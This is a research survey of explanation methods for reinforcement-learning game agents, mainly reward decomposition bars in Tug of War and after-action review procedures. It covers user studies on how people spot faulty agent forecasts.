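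Lin and colleagues also checked the forecasts by simulating what happened after each action. The average error was small by the end of training. However, the test situations came from the agents' own play, and the agents had trained against a single opponent, so this is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate in unfamiliar situations. The average error can also be small even when the errors in a few features are large.

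### Why the agent neglected its bottom base

With 17 features, the bars for a pair of actions fit on one screen. In one game, enemy Immortals threatened the agent's top base, which had too few Marines to defend it. The agent preferred to buy four Marine buildings and one Baneling building for the top lane. Lin and colleagues compared this with spending heavily on the bottom lane. The largest bar was for damage to the top base by Immortals. The agent predicted almost no such damage if it bought soldiers for the top lane, and about 80% if it did not. This explanation makes sense to anyone who knows the game.

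In the next example, the agent lost to an opponent it had not trained against. A large enemy force was attacking in the bottom lane, and the agent had 1,500 minerals, the game's currency, which was enough to defend the base. But it bought only one Baneling building for that lane, and it lost the game when the base fell. Lin and colleagues compared this purchase with a larger one in the same lane, of two Marine buildings and four Baneling buildings.

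The bars showed that the agent had taken the defence into account. One contribution favoured the larger purchase because it would protect the bottom base. A bigger one favoured the smaller purchase because of the damage that the agent's own Banelings would do in the top lane. Neither purchase put any soldiers in the top lane, so Lin and colleagues had to interpret this bar. They concluded that the agent was saving money to buy more top-lane Banelings later, and that its optimism about that attack outweighed the danger to the bottom base.

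The bars showed where the misjudgement lay, but the likely cause came from further analysis. The agent had never lost to such an attack in the bottom lane during training, so Lin and colleagues recommended training it against more varied opponents. In another lost game, the agent bought Banelings for the bottom lane when its top base was down to about 35% of its health. The bars again showed the expected attack outweighing the defence.

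These examples show a fault that a win rate near 100% would not reveal. Finding it depended on choosing the right comparison. Lin and colleagues knew the game well enough to pick an alternative that should have been better, out of what may have been hundreds. A user who had compared the agent's purchase with an obviously worse one could have seen a sensible explanation.

A large bar in an IGX also doesn't show whether an error is in the forecasts or in the weight. The bar's length is a weight times a difference between forecasts, so a contribution of 3 could come from a difference of 2 with a weight of 1.5, or from a difference of 1 with a weight of 3. In the lost game, the agent might have predicted too much top-lane damage or valued that damage too highly. The user needs to see the forecasts as well as the contributions to tell which.

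### Reading 131 bars

The larger agent's example comes from a game it won against its training opponent. The top lane was balanced, while enemy Immortals had the advantage in the bottom lane. The agent spent all its money on eight Marine buildings for the bottom lane. Lin and colleagues compared this with buying five Baneling buildings there, which would have been a poor choice because Immortals beat Banelings.

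There were too many bars for one figure, so the features were divided into 11 clusters, each with its own chart. The main feature in the MSX was F94, the damage that enemy Immortals would do to the agent's bottom base. The agent expected no such damage if it bought Marines and some if it bought Banelings. This difference is a clear reason for buying Marines, and a reader can check it against the rules of the game.

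The other charts were harder to read. Forecasts of future income were higher for the Baneling purchase because the agent predicted a longer game after it, with more time to collect money. The forecast number of Marines was higher after the Marine purchase but contributed almost nothing to the preference, which depended more on the damage Marines would do than on their number. So a user who picked out the biggest differences between the forecasts would have found some that had little to do with the decision.

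One contribution seemed to have the wrong sign. Having more Marines survive in the middle zone of the bottom lane counted against the Marine purchase, although having more survive closer to the enemy base counted in its favour. Lin and colleagues suggest that the middle zone may be too far from the enemy base. They may be right, but 131 bars will probably include a few that look odd, and someone who knows the game can usually think of a reason for them afterwards.

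The full display for these two actions has 262 prediction bars and 131 attribution bars, compared with 34 and 17 for the 17-feature agent. If the larger agent had a hundred available actions, a modest number for this game, it would have 13,100 predictions. A user could then compare 4,950 pairs of actions, each with its own set of 131 contributions. No one could read all of this for one decision, and a game can have 40 decisions.

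### Impossible forecasts behind a correct reason

The larger agent sometimes predicted negative numbers of surviving soldiers, which is impossible. Lin and colleagues list this as a training flaw and suggest adding a function to the network's output that turns negative values into zero.

The flaw was visible because the network could output any number for these features. All 17 outputs of the smaller agent lay between 0 and 1 by design, so it could not make an impossible forecast of this kind, though its forecasts could still be wrong. The suggested repair would similarly make errors harder to see in the larger agent. It would change a forecast of −3 soldiers to 0, which looks reasonable even if the right answer is 6.

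The MSX in this example put Immortal damage first and gave a sensible reason for buying Marines. Someone who read only that reason would have had no cause to look at the charts of surviving soldiers. The explanation would also have passed the soundness test, as the HRA agent's bars did in cliff-world even though they counted gold the agent would never collect. An MSX can therefore show that the agent's reasons for an action outweigh its reasons against it, without revealing that the forecasts behind those reasons are wrong.

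A faulty forecast can distort an explanation even when the screen doesn't show it. In the earlier example where C multiplied x and y, the weight on x was the average of y. Suppose the correct forecasts for y were 1 for both actions, but the agent predicted 2 for one of them. The bar for x would then show 3 instead of the correct 2. A short explanation that displayed only x would show the user this bar but not the forecast that distorted it. Lin and colleagues do not report whether the negative soldier counts had such an effect on F94.

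At the end of their paper, they call the MSX "critical to get a quick understanding of the agent's preference" and say that interface design will be important when there are many features. They write that such interfaces should let users "incrementally explore the IGX and GVFs of different actions flexibly and on demand". The negative counts are a good argument for including the GVFs, since a user who could open only the contributions might never see those counts.

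Lin and colleagues did not build that interface and left user studies to future work, so their examples don't show whether an outsider would open the right chart or how long it would take.

### Later tools for the same game

The same research group soon built an interface that showed more detail on request, for a different kind of agent. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a Tug of War agent that plans two waves ahead. The agent predicts the state of the map after various purchases by both players and chooses the purchase that leads to the best result against a strong reply. The interface first shows only the best line of play, and the user can then open the next-best action or follow a line further into the future.

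Five people who had developed the software or designed the agent used the software together for about four hours. They found predictions in which a damaged base regained health, which the rules do not allow, and others in which the enemy had Immortals without any building to produce them. They looked at games the agent had lost, focusing on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply. Opening details on demand worked for them, but they had to work out for themselves which details to open.

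*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) automated much of the search. Users write a rule that the predictions should obey, such as "a base's health cannot increase", and the interface finds every prediction that breaks it. The developers tried this on one lost game with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted changes from one state to the next. In 26,540 of them, about 26%, the health of the enemy's top base went up. The agent made these impossible predictions even though it won 80% to 90% of its games against a range of opponents. Seven graduate students with some training in reinforcement learning also used the tool, and 98 of the 126 rules they wrote followed from the game's rules.

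A rule of this kind would have caught every negative soldier count in the ESP agent's forecasts, however many actions there were. It would miss forecasts that were possible but wrong, and someone has to think of the rule first. It is still a better way to check thousands of forecasts than having a person read them. Neither tool displays an IGX, so neither tests the interface that Lin and colleagues recommended.

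### Tracing values back to the inputs

An IGX explains how the forecasts led to a preference, but does not explain the forecasts. For example, the F94 bar shows that expected Immortal damage mattered, but not which facts about the current map made the agent expect it. Attributing the forecasts to input features could identify those facts.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use the same averaging as SHAP to attribute three things to the inputs: the agent's behaviour, the outcomes it achieves, and its predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work often confused the three. For behaviour, they measure how the probability of an action changes as the agent's input features become known. For outcomes, they measure how much reward the agent would collect if some features were hidden when it chose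 its action in the state being explained. For predictions, they measure how the estimate of future reward changes as features become known. A feature that raises the expected reward equally for every action could matter a great deal to the estimate without affecting what the agent does.

In each case, the contributions add up to the difference between knowing all the features and knowing none. An IGX compares one action with another, which is closer to what most users would ask. A behaviour explanation also loses some information about agents like those in Tug of War. Outside training, they always take the action with the highest value, so its probability is 1 whether its value is slightly or much higher than the others.

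As with SHAP, exact calculation is impractical when there are many features, and here it also requires averaging over the possible states for each subset of features. *BXRL* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to estimate the contributions for any state and action. The estimates may not add up to the right total, so Beechey and Şimşek divide the difference equally among the features. If 13 contributions should sum to 1 but sum to only 0.87, each feature gets an extra 0.01, including any that should have had no contribution. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network would give exact values if training found the best possible solution. A real network has no such guarantee, and a user can't detect its errors by adding up the bars,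 because the correction always makes the total right.

This reduces the computation needed for long lists but does not shorten them. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) shorten them by using a neural network to compress each game image into 16 features before calculating SHAP values. They tried this on Ms. Pac-Man. Sixteen bars are manageable, but the network learned the features itself, so they have no names like "damage to the bottom base". For one of the three agents, all the bars were close to zero because it took the same action throughout the recorded games, which left no change in behaviour for the features to explain. Qian and colleagues also fitted simpler models, such as decision trees, to imitate the agents, and in their human study they asked people to predict actions from these models. The study therefore tested how well people could follow the simpler models and did not test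 how well they could read the bars.

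## An experiment with 124 people: reward bars, saliency maps or both

Anderson and colleagues tested whether explanations, including reward bars, would help people describe an agent and predict its next move. In September and October 2018, they ran a lab study with 124 Oregon State University students, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. They published the main results in 2019. A longer journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), added ratings of mental effort and an analysis of how people reached their predictions.

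The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and each decision is which quadrant to attack. It gains points when enemies take damage and loses points when it or its allies do. When it destroys its target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. All the students followed the same 14 decisions, during which the agent died four times.

At each decision, the students first saw only the map. They clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. Then they saw what the agent did and, in three of the four groups, an explanation of its choice. The explanation could therefore help only with later predictions. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words.

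### What was on the screen

The agent's six reward types were damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. Each of the four actions had a bar for each reward type, and the screen showed all 24 bars at once.

A saliency map is a picture showing which parts of an input the output is most sensitive to. To make one, Anderson and colleagues changed one property of one object, such as turning an enemy fort into a friendly one, and measured how much a predicted reward changed. A bigger change in either direction gave the object a brighter colour on the map, so a bright fort might have been a reason to attack or a reason not to. They did this for five properties: health, size, friend or enemy, city or fort, and whether the object was a tank. Five maps for each of 24 bars make 120 possible maps, or 140 if each action's total has its own set.

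Students who had only saliency maps saw five at once, in one row for the action the agent chose. Those who had both saliency maps and reward bars saw four rows at once, which makes 20 maps if every row had five.

| Group | Reward bars on screen | Saliency maps on screen | Engineering students |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| Saliency maps | 0 | 5 | 39% |
| Reward bars | 24 | 0 | 59% |
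| Both | 24 | 20 | 66% |

The last column shows that the groups with reward bars had more engineers. Anderson and colleagues assigned explanations at random to sessions of one to six people. In the group with no explanation, engineers tended to describe the agent slightly better (a correlation of 0.25). Across all four groups the correlation was only 0.08, so the imbalance probably had a small effect on the results.

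### Describing how the agent works

The researchers gave each description 25 points for each of four ideas it included: that the agent behaves consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Descriptions gained a few extra points for subtler observations and lost some for mistakes.

People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw none (F = 8.369, p = .005). If the explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about once in 200 experiments. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, while scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 31. The explanations made a substantial difference on average, but many people who saw none must have scored higher than many who saw both.

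Anderson and colleagues then pooled the groups to look at each explanation separately. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, did better than people who did not (F = 6.454, p = .0123). People who saw saliency maps also did better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant at the usual .05 level (F = 3.001, p = .0858).

They conclude that both explanations were needed for a significant improvement over none. They report no test comparing both explanations with reward bars alone, so this result doesn't show that the combination is better. One group can differ significantly from a baseline while another falls just short, even if the two groups hardly differ from each other.

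The scoring may also have favoured people with reward bars. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. The tutorial had told them that the bars showed the AI's prediction of its future score, so some may have learned this there rather than from reading 24 bars.

A flaw in the agent provides better evidence that people read the bars. The agent had learned by the SARSA rule, so its values allowed for random exploratory moves, including attacks on allies. After training, it seemed never to attack an ally if it had another option, but it still predicted heavy penalties for harming allies, often even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight people noticed these unfounded predictions, and all eight had seen reward bars. About half of the 124 students had the bars, so this would happen by chance less than once in 250 times. But more than 50 others saw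 the same bars and did not mention the problem.

The highest-scoring description came from a participant who saw both explanations and noticed that, by the third decision, the agent had begun to assign a positive value to its own destruction. If it survived, it might have to attack its allies, for which it predicted a large penalty. This was an impressive inference for someone with no AI training, and it would have been very hard to make from the map and the score alone.

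The evidence that saliency maps gave a special insight is weaker. Fifteen students noticed that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen the maps. About half of all the students had maps, so we would expect seven or eight of the fifteen to have seen them even if the maps made no difference.

### Predicting the next move

Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. At decisions 2, 3, 5 and 13, at least 75% of the people with no explanation were right. At decisions 10 and 12, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing a quadrant. Everyone who had only reward bars got decision 10 wrong.

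The bars did seem to help when there was an enemy tank on the map. The agent ignored these tanks unless there was no other enemy, even when a tank was attacking a friendly city. More than three-quarters of the students got decision 4 wrong, many because they expected the agent to deal with the tank. Of the 19 who got it right, 13 had seen reward bars. The two groups with bars were also the most accurate at the other two decisions with enemy tanks, 3 and 7. None of the six reward types was for damaging a tank, so an attentive student could have worked out the agent's priorities from the labels alone.

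The journal version examines the reasons people gave for their predictions. People with reward bars often predicted the action by imagining what the next set of bars would look like. People with only bars imagined an explanation about 3.5 times in 14 decisions, and people with both explanations did so about 3.3 times, compared with once for people with only maps. In the group with both, 91% of the imagined explanations involved only the bars.

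This habit may have drawn attention away from the game. People with only reward bars cited the current state of the map in an average of 9.1 of their 14 predictions, significantly less often than the other groups. People with no explanation cited it in 11.6. Anderson and colleagues say it is unclear whether the bars helped people predict the agent overall.

### Signs that the fullest screen was too much

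At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. At decision 6, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. One student with no explanation predicted this attack because that enemy's health was the lowest. Another, who had both explanations, tried to combine the tank's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong quadrant.

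These three decisions suggest overload but are not strong evidence of it. If all four groups were equally good, one particular group would come last and another particular group first in about one decision in 12, or roughly once in this experiment. The pattern appeared three times, but the researchers noticed it after seeing the results, and they explained it from people's comments without testing it statistically.

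The times are more convincing. Anderson and colleagues estimated how long people with both explanations should have taken by adding the extra time for bars and the extra time for maps to the time of the no-explanation group. The people with both took longer than this at every decision. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. However, the estimate assumed one row of saliency maps, and these people had four, so some of the excess could have come from looking at more maps rather than from difficulty combining them with the bars.

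Reward bars gave people the most insight into the agent, but they also took more effort to read. On a standard questionnaire, people who saw bars, with or without maps, reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = .007). The difference was about half a standard deviation, even though there were only 24 bars. People with both explanations felt more pressed for time than the separate effects of bars and maps would predict (p = .015).

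### Whether more explanation is better

The group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote the best descriptions, but this does not support advising designers to show as much as they can. That group had more kinds of information as well as more of it, including four times as many maps as the group with only maps. To find out whether the amount of information itself helps or hurts, researchers would have to vary the number of bars and keep everything else the same.

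The time limits were also generous. The group with both explanations had 17 timeouts, or roughly 4% of its decisions, with about 30 people making 14 decisions each. Few users would spend eight minutes choosing between four targets. A person watching Tug of War, with its 30-second waves, would have to pause the game to read at that pace. The benefit of showing both explanations might shrink or disappear under ordinary time pressure, while the extra effort would probably remain.

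In an earlier study of a Pacman agent, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted the agent's moves equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots, which is another reason not to add explanations by default. As in the later experiment, the results varied a lot between situations.

Anderson and colleagues recommend explanations on demand, so that people who find a decision easy can leave the details closed. This is sensible, but they did not test it, since every group saw its full explanation each time. People may also fail to ask for an explanation when they need one. At Decision 4, many students had a plausible reason to expect an attack on the tank, so they might not have thought they needed an explanation before the agent moved. Its choice could have surprised them into looking afterwards, but only if they were already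 watching that decision.

In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues wrote that none of the four arrangements had been best overall. They suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no explicit model of its world, and they turned to agents that plan ahead.

### Reward bars with summaries of behaviour

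Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried automatically choosing which decisions a user should examine. They used HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments when the choice of action matters most, judged by the gap between action values. They compared this with picking moments at random, and tested each selection with and without reward bars.

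They ran one study with a driving game (127 online participants after screening) and another with Ms. Pac-Man (159). People looked at several agents and judged which rewards each one prioritized, such as those for driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. The driving screens showed three reward types for each of five actions, or 15 bars at a time, and people could switch between eight moments for each agent. The Ms. Pac-Man screens showed only the four bars for the chosen action, at five moments.

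Reward bars improved people's judgements in both games, whichever way the moments were chosen (p-values between .014 and .018 for driving and below .001 for Ms. Pac-Man). HIGHLIGHTS without bars helped only in Ms. Pac-Man. When people already had bars, choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall.

HIGHLIGHTS may have helped when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars and HIGHLIGHTS judged this preference correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people with bars and random moments. The confidence intervals overlap, so this possible benefit still needs testing.

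These studies are better evidence that reward bars reveal an agent's priorities than that they help people understand the agent in general. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, because they display almost exactly what people had to judge. For Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had determined the right answers partly from the agents' values, which the bars show. The comparison also varied the format, since people without the bars watched short videos and people with them saw still images.

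Septon and colleagues trained the agents with HRA, so the bars could be inaccurate forecasts, like the gold in cliff-world. Testing people only on the agents' priorities would not reveal this. In the driving study, people with bars gave more correct answers than the others but were no more confident or satisfied, so satisfaction did not show who had understood more.

A different combination had a clearer benefit. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, showed people where the agent's car would have gone if it had taken its second-best action instead of its best one, next to the reward bars for both actions. There were three reward types, so people saw only six bars. In two studies, people understood the agents' preferences better with this combination than with either part alone. The pictures showed what each choice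 would lead to, which the bars could not show.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have directly repeated the 124-person experiment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine reward decomposition with other explanations, but these include the original experiment and the study by Amitai and colleagues. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also has people predict an agent's next move, but gives them written explanations. The finding that people described the agent best with both bars and maps therefore comes only from one small game, with about 30 people in each group.

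## Reviewing a game agent decision by decision

After the 124-person experiment, the researchers at Oregon State changed the agent and the way people studied it. The new agent plays Tug of War by looking ahead, so a user can see the situations it expects each purchase to lead to. The new procedure, After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), takes the user through one decision at a time with the same questions in the same order. Dodge and colleagues developed it because people had to invent a method for studying the agent while trying to understand it. Alan Fern, one of the researchers, says in an AIhub article that people who explored the agent freely varied greatly in how well they did.

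### The steps of the review

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader restates the aims of the exercise and asks the group open questions about what happened. The group agrees on an account, discusses what went wrong, and plans what to do differently. Hospitals, transport services and fire crews later adopted versions of it. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall. Those studies covered reviews of human performance, so they give a reason to try the method on an agent but don't show that it works there.

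*Keeping It "Organized and Logical"* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) adapts the review for one person who judges an agent with a facilitator's help. The person repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision under review.

| Step | What the person or facilitator has to answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will the review work, and what is the situation? |
| 2. Explain the agent's objectives | What is the agent trying to achieve? |
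| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | What should happen in the next few rounds? |
| 4. Identify what happened | What did happen in those rounds? |
| 5. Examine why it happened | Why did the rounds go that way, and why did the agent act as it did? |
| 6. Formalize learning from the decision | Would you let the agent make such decisions for you, and what would you change? |
| 7. Formalize learning overall | What went well, what went badly, and what should be different next time? |

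The facilitator covers the first two steps in a tutorial. At step 5, before seeing the agent's explanation, the person gives their own reason for what happened and notes anything good, bad or interesting on a card. Dodge and colleagues wanted people to question the agent's actions rather than accept them. Someone who has written down a prediction is more likely to notice when the agent does something else.

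### How the agent plans

The agent uses three neural networks. One ranks the purchases it could make now, another predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, and the third estimates the chance of winning from a given state. In the version that Lam and colleagues studied, the agent keeps its 20 highest-ranked purchases and considers 10 enemy replies to each, which gives 200 predicted states. From each of these states, it considers five more purchases and three replies to each, which gives 3,000 states one minute into the future. These purchases, replies and states form a search tree.

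The agent estimates its chance of winning from each final state and works backwards, assuming that the enemy will choose the reply that is worst for the agent. Suppose purchase A gives the agent a 90% chance of winning against one reply and 40% against another, while purchase B gives it 70% or 60%. A is worth 40% and B is worth 60%, so the agent chooses B. Each purchase's value comes from one line of play, which a user can follow to see what the agent expects.

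Going by Lam and colleagues' description, a predicted state consists of 68 numbers, including the health of each base, the buildings each player owns, and the soldiers of each type in each part of each lane. The whole tree for one decision therefore has more than 200,000 numbers, compared with 13,100 forecasts for the 131-feature agent when it has a hundred possible actions. The interface draws each state as a small map, which someone who knows the game can probably read much faster than 68 bars.

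The agent predicts a probability for each of the eight ways a game can end, two for each base, and the interface shows all eight as bars. Like the values behind reward bars, the agent's chance of winning is a sum, in this case of the probabilities of the four endings in which an enemy base loses.

### From an action to its consequences

A user of Lam and colleagues' interface starts with a replay of the game and can jump to any decision. A chart shows the agent's estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 purchases, from best to worst. Clicking a button opens the tree, which starts with the current state on the left. Each line then shows, from left to right, a box with the purchases the agent expects both players to make, the state it predicts will follow, another pair of purchases, another state, and the outcome bars. Only the best line is open at first, but the user can open the others.

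Mai and colleagues printed the first version's trees on paper, with none of these controls. Each tree showed the agent's four best purchases, the enemy's four best replies to the top purchase, the state predicted to follow, and a second round in the same form. They tested the trees with 11 students who were somewhat familiar with strategy games and had not taken an AI class. Each student watched a game with 22 decisions and reviewed eight of them, spending up to seven minutes on each.

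Most students said the questions helped them think in an organized way, though some found them repetitive. Seven liked the tree, one wanted it smaller, and three wanted it larger. One student thought the four purchases shown were not the best four. Another asked to see the worst option as well as the best, and one wanted "all the possible actions and all possible outcomes". No fixed diagram could have satisfied that last request, because there were up to tens of thousands of possible purchases. Mai and colleagues suggest letting people open different actions on demand.

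Several students also read too much into the tree. The agent looks only two rounds ahead, but they were sure they had found its long-term plan, and one thought it had been following a plan since the start of the game. A readable display carries this risk because people can turn a few correct predictions into a false story about the agent.

Mai and colleagues graded the students' comments on a six-level scale that teachers use to classify learning. All 11 students reached the fifth level, evaluation, at least once. This shows that they made and defended judgements about the agent, but not that the judgements were right. The study had no comparison group, so the students might have done as well without the procedure.

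### What the predicted futures added

A second study by Dodge and colleagues compared two displays. Its 22 participants were students without AI expertise, and all followed AAR/AI. Eleven saw an interactive tree with the agent's five best purchases and the futures it predicted for them. The other 11 saw the purchases and their values, but not the predicted futures. Both displays came from the same agent, so it made the same choices for both groups.

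The researchers counted how many statements about the agent's reasoning people based on the explanation. The group that saw predicted futures made 48 and the other group made 20. Ten of the 11 people who saw futures made at least one, compared with five of the 11 who did not. A difference as large as ten versus five would arise by chance about one time in 16.

The result suggests that people used the predicted futures, which is encouraging for a display that lets them trace an action to its consequences. But a tree that shows more also gives people more to comment on, and the count does not measure how many comments were correct. The researchers put 13 statements in a category for reports of flaws, nine of them from the group with futures, but this category also included comments from people who found the explanation confusing.

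### Flaws that the developers found

The five developers in Lam and colleagues' case study knew far more about the agent than these students did. They collected 13 games that the agent had lost and soon gave up on reviewing the early decisions, when it rated most purchases about equally likely to lead to a win. Besides the healing bases and unexplained Immortals, they found flaws in how the agent handled the two lanes and the end of the game.

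Soldiers never cross between lanes, so purchases in the top lane cannot change how many soldiers the bottom lane has. In one tree, both players bought only top-lane buildings, but the predicted number of Marines in the bottom lane still depended on which buildings they bought. In another, the agent predicted that its base would be destroyed but kept planning. It gave itself some chance of winning from an impossible next state, and this chance passed back up the tree and made a losing purchase look better than it was.

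The developers also wrote a script that searched six lost games for bases that regained health. In four of the games, the agent had made this mistake shortly before it lost. In some cases it predicted that a base's health would rise by more than 10%, an error that could easily change its choice in a close game.

Lam and colleagues thought that the agent probably played better than most people with some experience of the game, so watching its moves might not have revealed these flaws. Many of the flaws were easy to recognize in the tree because they broke simple rules, but it was hard to decide which of the thousands of predicted states to inspect. They suggested that users might need a structured procedure for choosing.

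### Finding faults with and without the procedure

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure in a controlled experiment. They recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least 10 hours and had no training in AI. They assigned 33 people to the AAR/AI group and 32 to a comparison group by coin flip. Everyone watched the same game, which the agent lost, and looked for problems in its explanations of decisions 8 and 15. Participants could spend 10 to 40 minutes on each decision.

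The explanations contained 10 faults, five at each decision. All were based on the agent's own mistakes, but Khanna and colleagues exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot tests rarely noticed the subtle ones. In one, the agent expected to have 21 Marines in the top lane, where it owned four Marine buildings and could have had at most four Marines. In another, the agent expected to win even though one of its bases had no health left.

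Both groups predicted the agent's purchase before they watched it. Afterwards, both said what the agent had done, and the AAR/AI group also said why they thought it had done so and what they would change. The AAR/AI group answered the same three questions about each problem they found in the tree, and could give the problem a label. They also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another. The comparison group could move around the tree freely and only had to mark each problem, describe it, and say how sure they were.

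Khanna and colleagues gave people half the credit for a fault if they marked the right place and the other half if they described the fault correctly.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Credit for the 10 faults (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Credit per report (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

With the procedure, the average person earned the equivalent of 2.3 faults out of 10, compared with 0.8 without it. The difference in recall is very unlikely to be chance (p < .0001), while the difference in precision only just passed the usual threshold (p = .046). More people in the AAR/AI group than in the comparison group found each of the 10 faults. No one in the comparison group found the one fault that the researchers had not exaggerated, a violation of the rule that the lanes are independent.

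The average credit was about 2.9 times as high with AAR/AI as without it, which is a large improvement. Khanna and colleagues write that people with AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but this overstates the benefit because the figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities.

A person's precision fell if they reported the same fault twice, or if they marked a place and then decided that nothing was wrong with it, so the low precision does not mean that more than 80% of the reports were false alarms. People in the AAR/AI group often decided that nothing was wrong with a place they had marked, giving 70 labels such as "no problem". Some of their extra reports may have come from filling in forms rather than from finding more faults.

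Even with the procedure, people earned less than a quarter of the available credit. Khanna and colleagues had chosen both decisions for their faults and made most of those faults easier to see, so an ordinary user would probably do worse. The researchers think the two-hour sessions were too short, and they deliberately didn't tell people what counted as a problem.

### Where the improvement came from

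Both groups saw the same display and predicted the agent's move in advance, so neither of these can explain the difference between the groups. The remaining explanation is a combination of other factors, including the additional questions, the labels, the rule about finishing each row, and the time people spent.

People in the AAR/AI group spent significantly longer on both decisions (p = .025 and .013). Khanna and colleagues report no comparison at equal time, so some or all of the gain could have come from looking for longer, which can help people find more faults and describe them more accurately. More guessing is an unlikely explanation, since extra guesses would have lowered the credit per report instead of raising it.

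The row rule may have helped as well. It kept people from stopping partway through a line of play, and they could see some of the faults only by comparing neighbouring states closely. An experiment could test this by giving one group the row rule without the questions, another group the questions without the rule, and both groups the same amount of time.

The evidence for labels is weaker. People whose labels named something about the game, the agent's reasoning or its arithmetic tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. Writing such a label may help people notice a pattern, or people who have already understood the fault may write better labels. Only the AAR/AI group could use labels, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

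The procedure did not seem to make the task feel harder. The groups gave similar ratings of mental effort and time pressure, although 14 of the 65 people did not complete the questionnaire. For a user with many decisions to check, the extra time is probably the main drawback.

The experiment also does not settle whether an on-demand display is useful. Khanna and colleagues selected five of the agent's 20 purchases (the best two, the middle one and the worst two), and people could not open any others. They could zoom in or hide parts of the tree, but they always started with the same material. Khanna and colleagues restricted the material because people who explore freely see different things, which makes their scores hard to compare. Anyone who tests Lin and colleagues' recommendation will face the same difficulty.

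### Starting from the whole game

In these studies, the researchers chose which decisions people would examine, but a real user has up to 40 to choose from. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021), in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?*, redesigned the interface so that the review starts with the whole game and then narrows down. Their redesign was published before Khanna and colleagues' experiment but was done after it.

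For the whole game, charts show the health of the bases, the forces in each lane, and the agent's estimated chances of winning with each possible purchase. The user fills in a form about which moments look worth investigating. For a single decision, the user predicts the agent's purchase, watches the replay, and describes what happened. A small summary compares the agent's prediction with what happened, so the user can skip the replay.

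At the third level, the explanation, the tree now runs from left to right, with one row for each purchase. The selected purchase is at the top with a sentence that gives its chance of winning, and most of the others stay collapsed until the user opens them. Tabatabai and colleagues leave out the internal workings of the neural networks because they think people without AI training are unlikely to want them.

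They illustrate the design with an imaginary user, Jane, who wants to know why the agent lost. In the health chart, she sees the agent's bottom base start to lose health sharply at decision 13. The chart of forces shows that the enemy began building an advantage in that lane at decision 11. She opens the summary for that decision and finds that the enemy bought nine Marines, although the agent had predicted that it would buy one Immortal.

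Jane expects the agent to respond in the bottom lane at decision 12, but the replay shows it buying in the top lane. She then opens the tree and sees that the agent estimated a 98% or 99% chance of winning for most purchases, including many in the bottom lane. She concludes that the agent considered defending the base but underestimated how urgent it was, and recommends more training in similar situations. The values support her reading, because most are so close that they gave the agent no strong reason to choose the top lane.

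She then finds a stranger result at decision 13. The agent gives one purchase a 98.7% chance of winning and another a 0.5% chance, although the two differ by a single Marine. Jane blames the network that predicts future states, but Lam and colleagues had attributed a very similar flaw to the network that estimates the chance of winning. Jane could check which network is at fault by comparing the predicted states in the two rows. If they are nearly the same, the problem is probably in the network that estimates the chance of winning.

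The example uses the trained agent's real behaviour, but the designers wrote Jane's part and knew where the interesting decisions were. They did not test the redesign with users. Khanna and colleagues' results cannot substitute for such a test, because their participants never had to choose which decision to examine.

Later work has kept the idea of a review but changed its form. For example, in the 2025 paper *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review*, a language model answers whatever questions people ask about their AI teammate.

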